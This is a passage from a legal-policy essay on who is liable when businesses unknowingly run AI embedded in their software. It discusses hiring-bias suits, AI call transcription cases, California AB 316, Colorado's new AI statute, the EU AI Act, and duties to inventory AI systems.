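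Workday is not the applicants' employer, so the main question has been whether it can be liable at all. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This theory is harder to apply to unrecognised AI, because if an update starts rejecting applicants without the employer's knowledge, the vendor can argue that the employer never delegated anything.

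A later ruling in the case reduces that problem under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on its customers' liability. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. An applicant could therefore have a claim against the vendor without first showing that the employer did wrong.

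In March 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* held that federal age-bias law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then she had ruled on which claims could proceed, but nobody had decided whether the software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday told Reuters the claims are false and its tools do not make hiring decisions. It also reports that few suits have been brought over employers' use of such tools, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that an employer uses AI.

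Private suits matter more now because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had never brought its own suit over an employer's AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

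In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In the department's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, while the applicant must prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative. An applicant who does not know that a model exists could hardly meet either requirement, since both depend on identifying the practice.

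The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, not judges, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. The EEOC has also been preparing to rescind much of its long-standing guidance on how employers can justify their selection methods. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. An employer that discovers a ranking model in its software therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement than it did in 2024, but about the same risk of being sued by applicants.

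### Arguing that the AI acted on its own

Defendants that knew they were running AI have sometimes tried to blame it, most famously in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this a remarkable submission and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

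Air Canada knew it had a chatbot, so the ruling does not address AI that a company is unaware of, and a Canadian small-claims ruling does not bind American courts. Its reasoning could still apply to such a company. The tribunal said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. On that reasoning, a bakery would be responsible for an assistant that its website company had added without telling it. But the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the bakery could reply that it could not take care over an assistant it did not know about. The customer would respond that the bakery should have checked its own website.

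California now bars the airline's argument by statute. Under Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have caused harm may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's definition of AI is broad enough to include the clinic's ranking model, since it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

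The section does not require that the defendant knew it was using AI, so the bar probably applies to the clinic. It would have very little effect on the clinic's defence, because the clinic would plead its own ignorance, not the model's autonomy. The statute also preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else, such as the vendor. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a California Legislature analysis of *AB 316* (2025).

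The difference between the arguments AB 316 forbids and those it permits could be small. A clinic's lawyer could not argue that "the model did this by itself", so would argue instead that "nobody could have foreseen that the software would do this", which is permitted as evidence about foreseeability. The statute also does not create a new claim or lower the standard of proof. The patient must still establish negligence or some other ground for liability, so AB 316 does little to solve the problem of unrecognised AI.

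### AI that listens to phone calls

The lawsuits closest to a case of unrecognised AI involve telephone software. Megan Lisota, a patient of the dental chain Tru Family Dental, phoned her clinic several times over two years. The chain had outsourced its office work to Heartland Dental, which had moved its clinics onto a phone system from RingCentral. RingCentral's AI transcribed calls as they happened, summarised them and analysed the callers' tone. Lisota said nobody had told her, and sued Heartland and RingCentral under the Federal Wiretap Act, which lets people seek damages from anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication or procures someone else to do so.

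In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that Lisota could sue, because secret listening resembles an invasion of privacy that courts have long recognised. But it dismissed her claim. The federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge found that listening to calls was part of what RingCentral sold. Since RingCentral had not unlawfully intercepted anything, Heartland could not be liable for procuring an interception. Lisota amended her complaint, but the judge dismissed it again in July on the same ground (Busch, *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*). The second dismissal was with prejudice, so she cannot file the claim again (Becker's, *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*).

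Heartland knew what it had bought and used the AI to sort callers and spot missed chances to book appointments, so the ruling does not address a deployer that was unaware. The judge relied heavily on RingCentral's advertising, which described its phone system as AI-powered. A vendor that added the same feature to an ordinary phone service without mentioning AI would have more trouble arguing that listening was essential to the service it sold. Some courts, however, read the exemption more broadly and ask only whether the provider had a legitimate business purpose.

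The dental chain, which Lisota did not sue, looks most like an unaware deployer. Its phone system came through a contractor's contractor, and nobody argued that it had expressly agreed to let RingCentral listen. That mattered for a second defence, because under the federal Act one party to a call can consent for both. If the chain's own staff had answered, its consent would have been enough. The defendants said that the chain had contracted with Heartland to get exactly these services. The judge thought this raised questions of agency and authority that neither side had briefed, and left them open. If she had reached them, she would have had to decide whether a clinic can consent, through its supplier, to AI it may not know about.

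If Lisota had sued the chain, her claim would probably have failed anyway, because the Act covers only intentional conduct and it is hard to intentionally procure an interception without knowing of it. She would have had a different case in a state such as California, where privacy law generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to its recording, but she brought no state claim of that kind (Holland & Knight, 2026).

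Callers have had more success under California law, at least against vendors. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google, alleging that its call-centre AI had listened to them. The court let the claim proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google could use what it heard for its own purposes. As in *Mobley*, the defendant was the company that supplied the AI, and the court did not have to decide what the supplier's customers knew.

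## The case for liability only with knowledge

The Wiretap Act covers only intentional conduct, which would probably have protected the dental chain in *Lisota*. Supporters of a knowledge-based standard would apply a similar limit to all unrecognised AI. The clinic would then be liable for the ranking model only if it knew about the model or had deliberately avoided finding out.

### Blame and awareness

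The idea behind this rule goes back to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that what people do through ignorance is not voluntary, though he would still punish those who are to blame for their ignorance, such as drunks. Gideon Rosen took the idea much further in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), arguing that someone who does wrong through ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Their ignorance usually comes from an earlier failure, such as not checking something. If they did not realise then that they ought to check, they are to blame for that failure only if they are to blame for not realising, and so on back to a point where they knowingly did wrong.

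On this view, the practice manager who left the release notes unopened is to blame for the injury only if she at some point realised that she ought to read them and chose not to. Most people who ignore such emails probably never consider whether they should read them.

George Sher disagrees in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a problem there and forgets the dog. She never decides to take a risk, yet most people would blame her. The example is a good answer to Rosen, but it fits the clinic less well, because the woman knew the dog was in the car, whereas nobody at the clinic ever knew about the model.

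Bertolini says liability does not have to imply blame. But a law that takes money from a blameless clinic needs some other justification, and the vendor could have prevented the harm more cheaply. The clinic cannot supervise a model it does not know about, and it has no particular reason to check the bottom of a list it believes is in order of arrival.

Negligence law already protects a clinic that asked its vendor whether a product used AI and got a false answer. A knowledge rule also protects clinics that never asked, which is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that small businesses can follow it without hiring a lawyer. A baker who cannot tell how much a jury will expect her to search for AI can still act when someone tells her she is using it.

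### Notice and the duty to act

Such a rule would have to specify which fact the deployer must know. If the deployer had to know that the model made dangerous mistakes, a clinic that chose the model itself would not be liable until somebody discovered that it ranked certain symptoms too low. That seems far too lenient. The fairness argument only requires that the clinic know a model is ranking its messages, because the clinic can then start to supervise it.

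The rule would work best if an ordinary duty of care began when the deployer learned of the AI, with some time allowed to act. Suppose the vendor writes to the clinic on 1 March that it has switched on the ranking. The clinic might reasonably take a week to introduce an end-of-day check. It would not be liable for an injury on 2 March, but it would be liable for one in April if it had done nothing. A dated letter also makes the patient's case easier to prove.

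Wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid knowing, and *Global-Tech v. SEB* shows what sort of evidence is enough to prove it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and cleared the design. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too easy to meet. But it upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because a jury could find that the company strongly suspected SEB's fryer was patented and had kept its lawyer from finding the patent.

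Similarly, suppose a clinic's practice manager hears about the ranking from a neighbouring clinic, then hires a consultant to list the clinic's AI but leaves the messaging software off the list of programs to examine. She would probably be wilfully blind, though she would not be if she had simply never hired a consultant.

### Online hosts and New York landlords

Sites that host users' uploads, such as video sites, have worked under a knowledge rule since the 1990s. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a host owes no damages for a user's infringing upload if it does not know about the infringement, is not aware of facts that make it apparent, and removes the material quickly once it finds out. Copyright owners can trigger the duty to remove a file by sending a notice that identifies it, but hosts do not have to monitor uploads. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court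 held that a host does not lose this protection just because it knows that infringement is common on its site. It must know about particular infringing items, though the court also held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge.

The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar rule and forbids member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything. European courts have read the knowledge requirement more loosely. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a host loses its protection if it is aware of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the illegality, a standard close to negligence.

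The comparison with online hosts only partly supports a knowledge rule for deployers. Nobody can review every upload to a large video site, but a clinic has perhaps thirty programs and picked each of them. Notices also work well against a pirated film because it stays online until somebody removes it. When a delayed message injures a patient, a notice sent afterward is too late to prevent the injury, and the patient cannot warn the clinic beforehand about a model that neither of them has heard of. Only the vendor could give notice in time.

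New York's law on rent-setting software is closer to the clinic's case because it applies to the businesses that use the software. Since December 2025, it has been illegal for landlords to "knowingly or with reckless disregard" set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Roughly, such software collects rents and similar data from several landlords, runs the data through an algorithm and recommends prices. A landlord whose software begins using competitors' data after an unannounced update does not break this rule.

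Reckless disregard is easier to prove than wilful blindness. A landlord who realises there is a serious risk that the software uses competitors' data, and carries on using it, can be reckless without taking any step to stay ignorant. Under the same test, a practice manager who heard about the ranking from a neighbouring clinic and did nothing could be liable.

### Colorado's law

Colorado has gone further than most states in specifying who must know what. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain within thirty days what role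 the system played and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

The bill replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. That act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI, so it could have covered a deployer that carelessly failed to notice its AI. The new law drops that duty, along with compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

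Most clinics are exempt because federal health privacy law (HIPAA) already covers them, but the exemption does not extend to hiring. Suppose the clinic advertises for a receptionist through a recruitment platform. In an update, the platform's operator adds a ranking component without telling the software house that wrote it. The component ranks the clinic's 200 applicants, and the practice manager reads only the first thirty. Neither the clinic nor the software house knows that the component is ranking applicants.

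The software house has no duties under the Act, because the definition of "developer" leaves out anyone whose component went into such a system "without the actual knowledge of the person". The definition of "deployer" has no such exception and covers any person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered system. A court would probably conclude that the legislators left the exception out deliberately, although the clinic might argue that nobody can deploy something they have never heard of.

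The attorney general's first draft of the rules did not help the clinic either. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, defined "deploy" as using a covered system in a way that materially influences a decision, and did not mention knowledge. The draft also provided that a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision, which a deployer unaware of the system could not do.

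The clinic would therefore break the Act as soon as it rejected someone, because it gave that applicant no notice beforehand. The deployer has to supply details such as the system's name, version and data sources only as far as the developer has provided them, but the Act puts no such limit on the duty to give notice or to describe the system's role.

There is a reasonable case for treating the clinic and its software vendor differently. Applicants deal with the clinic, not the vendor, so only the clinic can tell them about the AI. But the clinic can do that only if the vendor tells it first.

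#### What vendors must tell deployers

The Act requires developers to make basic documentation available and to notify each deployer of material updates. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. This would help a clinic that reads these notices, but there are gaps.

Developers have to give notice only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has gone live. The duty also concerns changes to a covered system, so a vendor could argue that it does not apply to the update that first turns ordinary software into one. The vendor would still have to make its documentation available, but could do so on a web page that nobody at the clinic visits. A developer also owes these duties only if the system was, for example, marketed, configured or sold to influence such decisions. A vendor that advertised "smart sort"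 as a convenience might argue that it was not, but the clinic would still be a deployer.

#### Enforcement and lawsuits

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must first send a notice and allow sixty days to fix it. Many unaware deployers would first learn of the AI from that notice, so in practice the Act would work rather like the rule for online hosts.

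A deployer can lose its right to a warning if it violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. A deployer that did not know it was running AI can still lose the right for repeated violations, since a clinic that has rejected 170 applicants without notice has arguably broken the law 170 times. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks for both terms to cover only systemic or uncorrected violations. The right to a warning expires for all deployers on 1 January 2030.

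The Act gives applicants no new right to sue, but they can still bring claims under Colorado's existing discrimination law. The court must then divide fault between deployer and developer. An earlier version of the plan would have made the developer liable whenever a deployer used the tool as designed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Under that version, the clinic would probably have owed nothing. Under the Act, it can argue that a vendor that switched on a ranking without telling it bears nearly all the fault, and the vendor can reply that the clinic should have noticed. The clinic's ignorance would affect its share of the fault but would not be a complete defence.

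The clinic cannot avoid its share by contract either, because the Act voids any term between a developer and a deployer that indemnifies one of them for its own part in the discrimination. The Act does allow them to insure.

#### Rules and litigation since May

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, and held a hearing on a revised draft on 26 October. According to Crenshaw, the revised draft presumes that a deployer knows where its vendor got the personal data it uses. This presumption would give deployers a kind of constructive knowledge, and the Chamber wants it removed. Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. A lawyer for EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

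Crenshaw also reports that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. An unaware deployer could hardly commit an intentional violation, but the Chamber objects that such a statement does not bind the office later. Small organisations have some reason to worry. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the Act has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits too. The five-person bakery would therefore have the same duties as a hospital's recruitment department.

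The Act may take effect before anyone can enforce it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act on constitutional grounds, and the federal government joined the challenge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the resulting order, which also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and the docket showed none by 16 November. Read literally, the order would permanently protect a deployer that broke the law in January, before any ruling.

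### Whether the rule rewards not looking

The main objection to a knowledge rule is that a deployer can only lose by checking whether it is running AI. If the clinic asks its vendor and learns about the model, it has to do something about it, but it has no obligation if it never asks.

Early internet law had the same problem, because a service was safer if it never looked at what it carried. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that an online service was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the contents. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that a competing service could be liable as a publisher, largely because it screened what its users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services whether or not they moderate.

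Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its liability protection just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, although it must act on what it finds. A knowledge rule for AI could also protect deployers that search, for example by giving a clinic thirty days to deal with any model it discovered. That would make searching less risky but give the clinic little reason to do it.

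Supporters of a knowledge rule reply that wilful blindness and vendors' duties to give notice would cover deployers who never ask what they are running. Wilful blindness covers very few of them, because it requires a person to suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it, and the least curious managers do neither. Such a manager may know that a lot of software now contains AI, but under the reasoning in *Viacom* that would not count as knowing about the model in her inbox.

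A duty on vendors to give notice would do much more, provided that a delivered notice was enough even if nobody read it, as it is under Minnesota's partnership rules. But vendors would have an incentive to send notices about everything, because each one would shift some risk to their customers. If thirty vendors all wrote that their products "may use AI", the clinic would legally know about all of them but would have learnt almost nothing. Notices should therefore have to describe what the AI does and what has changed.

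Even a good notice can fail to reach the deployer. In *Lisota*, the phone company's customer was the contractor, so a notice about the AI could have gone to the contractor and never reached the dental clinics. A dishonest vendor will not send a notice. With shadow AI, the notice goes to the employee who signed up, and the organisation is liable only if the law treats it as knowing what the employee knows. Vendors' notices would therefore deal with much of the AI that honest vendors add to software they sell directly, but rather little of the rest.

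Requiring knowledge puts the first person injured at a disadvantage. The common law had a comparable rule for dogs. An owner was strictly liable for a bite only if they knew or had reason to know the dog was dangerous. Many American states have since made owners liable for a first bite as well.

### The clinic under a knowledge rule

Under the simplest version of the rule, neither the clinic that never opened its release notes nor the clinic that questioned its vendor would be liable to the patient for the model's mistake. If a delivered notice counted as knowledge, the first clinic would be liable, provided that it had had time to act and the notes had mentioned "predicted urgency" rather than only "performance improvements". Either clinic would be liable to the next patient hurt the same way if it left the ranking unsupervised after learning how the first patient had been hurt.

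Colorado's Act would do little for this patient. The HIPAA exemption also covers companies that handle patients' data for a clinic, so the Act would not require the messaging vendor to announce its update. The clinic would have to give its patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", but it could probably put a sentence in its privacy leaflet without anybody checking which technologies it uses.

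The patient could still argue that the clinic was careless to leave a message unopened for two days, unless the knowledge rule replaced ordinary negligence whenever AI was involved. If it did, the patient would be worse off because a model, rather than a receptionist, had misplaced the message, an outcome the European expert group wanted to prevent. A legislature could avoid this by preserving existing claims, as Colorado's Act does.

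## Laws that require organisations to find and record their AI

Strict liability, negligence and a knowledge rule all depend on somebody suing, and a patient who never learns that a model ranked the message has little reason to sue over it. A legislature could instead require organisations to find and record their AI before it hurts anyone, and have a regulator enforce the duty. Damages would then be secondary, mainly compensating people the regulation failed to protect.

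The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better than lawsuits when the people causing harm could not pay for it or would probably never face a claim. He thought lawsuits work better when private parties understand their own risks better than a regulator could, and that they are cheaper to run because courts get involved only after an accident. In his view, neither was enough by itself.

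Two of his points favour regulating unrecognised AI. A bakery could not pay for a fatal allergic reaction, and many people harmed by hidden AI will never find out that it was involved. His point about knowledge supports regulation less clearly. The clinic doesn't know about the ranking model, and no regulator knows what is in the clinic's inbox either. But regulators do know that vendors are adding AI to ordinary software, and can tell everyone to check.

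### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, and leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The definition does not mention whether the deployer knows it is using AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's full text with this year's amendments.

A deployer that did not know about its AI might rely on the word "authority". In the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices, it means responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people use it, and the clinic never decided to deploy a ranking model. A regulator would probably answer that the clinic chose the messaging software and let the vendor update it. The argument is stronger for an employer whose staff used a chatbot it had banned, unless the employer never enforced the ban.

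Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out deployers' main duties, which cover only high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and appoint competent people to oversee it. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them.

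Article 26 does not require a private company to draw up an AI inventory, a record of the AI systems it uses, what each does and who is responsible for it. But in practice the company has to look for these systems, because it cannot appoint someone to oversee a system it hasn't found. The article also has no exception for a deployer that did not know it was using AI. Suppose the clinic were in the EU and its recruitment platform began ranking applicants after an unannounced update. The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the clinic would break Article 26 if it didn't tell the applicants it was using the system.

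Ignorance matters more when an authority decides on a fine, because it must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them three weeks before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. Modulos adds that systems already on the market by then are exempt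 until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A ranking feature that a vendor quietly added in 2025 could therefore escape these duties for years.

Some of the Act's bans already apply, and a deployer can break them unknowingly. Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If an update to a call centre's phone software starts scoring how cheerful the staff sound, the employer could break the ban before it notices the feature. The ban covers use of such a system and does not mention intent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

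### A duty to look for clinical tools

Section 92.210 of the US health department's regulations bars health providers and insurers that receive the department's funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". It also expressly gives them "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" the tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

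The department issued the rule in 2024, and the duty to search began in May 2025. The rule was still in the federal code on 8 February 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

Under this rule, a provider can't plead ignorance if it never looked for AI in its software, but it has complied if it looked properly and missed something. The clinic that questioned its vendor would probably have met the duty if it had also checked its other software. The clinic that ignored its release notes could have broken the rule even if none of its tools had led to unfair treatment.

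The rule also has an advantage over laws about AI, because nobody has to recognise a tool as AI before the duty applies. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, by the law firm McDermott, explains that the rule covers non-automated tools as well, so a paper chart can count. A nurse who thinks of the ranking as a new sort setting can still list it.

However, the rule might not cover the clinic's model. It excludes tools for scheduling patients, and the vendor could say that ordering an inbox is much the same, though ranking messages by medical urgency seems closer to clinical judgment. Coverage also depends on whether the model uses an input on the rule's list. If the model takes the patient's age from the medical record, the rule applies, but it is unclear whether a model that reads only the message "measures" age because some patients mention theirs.

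McDermott notes that the department does not say how often providers must check their tools. When it issued the rule, the department said it would consider a provider's size and resources, whether the developer had warned the provider of possible discrimination, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating its tools. This flexibility would help a clinic with one practice manager. It also makes breaches hard to see from outside, because nobody has to publish what they found.

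### The federal government's own inventories

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 statute, the Advancing American AI Act, require most US federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. These inventories are one of the best tests of whether such a duty works, because outside auditors have repeatedly checked them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found many errors in the early inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses between them, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or mistakes, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

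The Small Business Administration (SBA) failed to find its own AI. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) reports that the SBA published no inventory for 2021 to 2023 because it believed it had nothing to report, although it had been using machine learning since 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials told GAO that they had asked only the office of the chief information officer. The mistake was not a legal excuse, but the SBA faced no penalty beyond criticism.

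In 2024 the SBA set up a central form for staff to report AI and compiled an internal list of 21 uses. It never published the list, and officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left. The SBA's first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. Six months later, the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

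Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the latest government-wide inventory, released on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, and that about half of the uses are pilots or in operation. It puts the increase over the previous year at 105%, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. The two outlets seem to have started from different totals for 2024. Neither figure measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was mostly because the agency had started to include research projects in its reporting.

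For the first time, some agencies published a separate list of commercial products that contain AI, including Adobe software and iPhones. To make such a list, an organisation has to consider its ordinary software, so it could find much of the embedded AI that a list of AI projects would miss.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City imposed a similar duty on private employers with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the software is being used. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

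*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to measure how many employers complied with the law. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to thirty minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report.

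The figures can't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program and only one would have to comply, depending on how their recruiters treat the scores. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

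An employer's website may have no report because the employer has no such software, because its lawyers think its software falls outside the rules, or because it is ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing report is a breach. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

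The study lists seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. Running a ranking tool without knowing it is not among them, but the website of an employer doing so would look the same as the others. That employer would also be breaking the law, since the duty does not depend on what the employer knew. Applicants would be unlikely to complain about a tool that neither they nor the employer had noticed.

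Employers that know about their tools also have a reason not to publish audits, because a report showing that a tool favours one group could help a rejected applicant to sue. The usual warning sign is a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below four-fifths, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published reports therefore probably underrepresent tools with low ratios.

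The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also tested the city's 311 telephone line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

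All 32 companies had published an audit, so the 17 problems came from employers that had tried to comply. The review provides little information about the far larger number that had published nothing. The department accepted most of the recommendations, but it declined to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any with so few reports and complaints.

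The city's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which tools they use. A spokesperson replied that this year's report listed a record number of tools.

A legislature could reduce the problem by making employers list the tools they consider exempt and give a reason for each. Federal agencies already do something like this. They must manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, and the latest inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. Because the agencies published those decisions, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution was able to criticise them. She told FedScoop that many agencies justified them by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which she considers an extremely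 narrow test.

### Using the breach in a damages claim

An organisation's breach of one of these laws can also help an injured person win damages, even if the law gives them no right to sue. American courts call the strongest version of this *negligence per se*. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, but the other side still had to show that the missing lights had contributed to the crash.

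The law must also aim to prevent the kind of harm that happened. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a ship carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost the case because the pens were meant to prevent disease. The patient could face the same problem with the federal health rule, which aims to prevent discrimination. A breach might help a patient whose chest pains the model had ranked low because she was a woman, but not one whose message it had misread.

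The health rule also requires only "reasonable efforts", so a jury would still have to decide what was reasonable. The rule may be more useful for deciding whether a clinic "should know" what its software does. The Connecticut homeowner in Florida won because she had no duty to inspect her deck for a police officer. A patient could argue that the health rule gives clinics a duty to inspect at least some of their tools, and that a careful clinic would have found the ranking model when it did so.

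Ignorance can still be an excuse in a damages claim. The Restatement (Third) of Torts excuses someone who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply. The clinic that received a false answer from its vendor could probably rely on this, but the one that left its release notes unopened could not. Even after a breach, then, a court still has to consider what a reasonable check would have found. Some states also treat a breach only as evidence of carelessness, as New York generally does for city laws, including Local Law 144.

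Germany and France have comparable rules. Under section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate them for the harm. Unlike most ordinary German negligence claims, this claim can cover purely financial loss, so it could help a rejected applicant or borrower. The defendant must still be at fault, but courts often presume fault once the claimant has proved the breach, so an unaware deployer would have to show that it could not have known. French courts generally go further and treat breaking a legal duty as a fault in itself.

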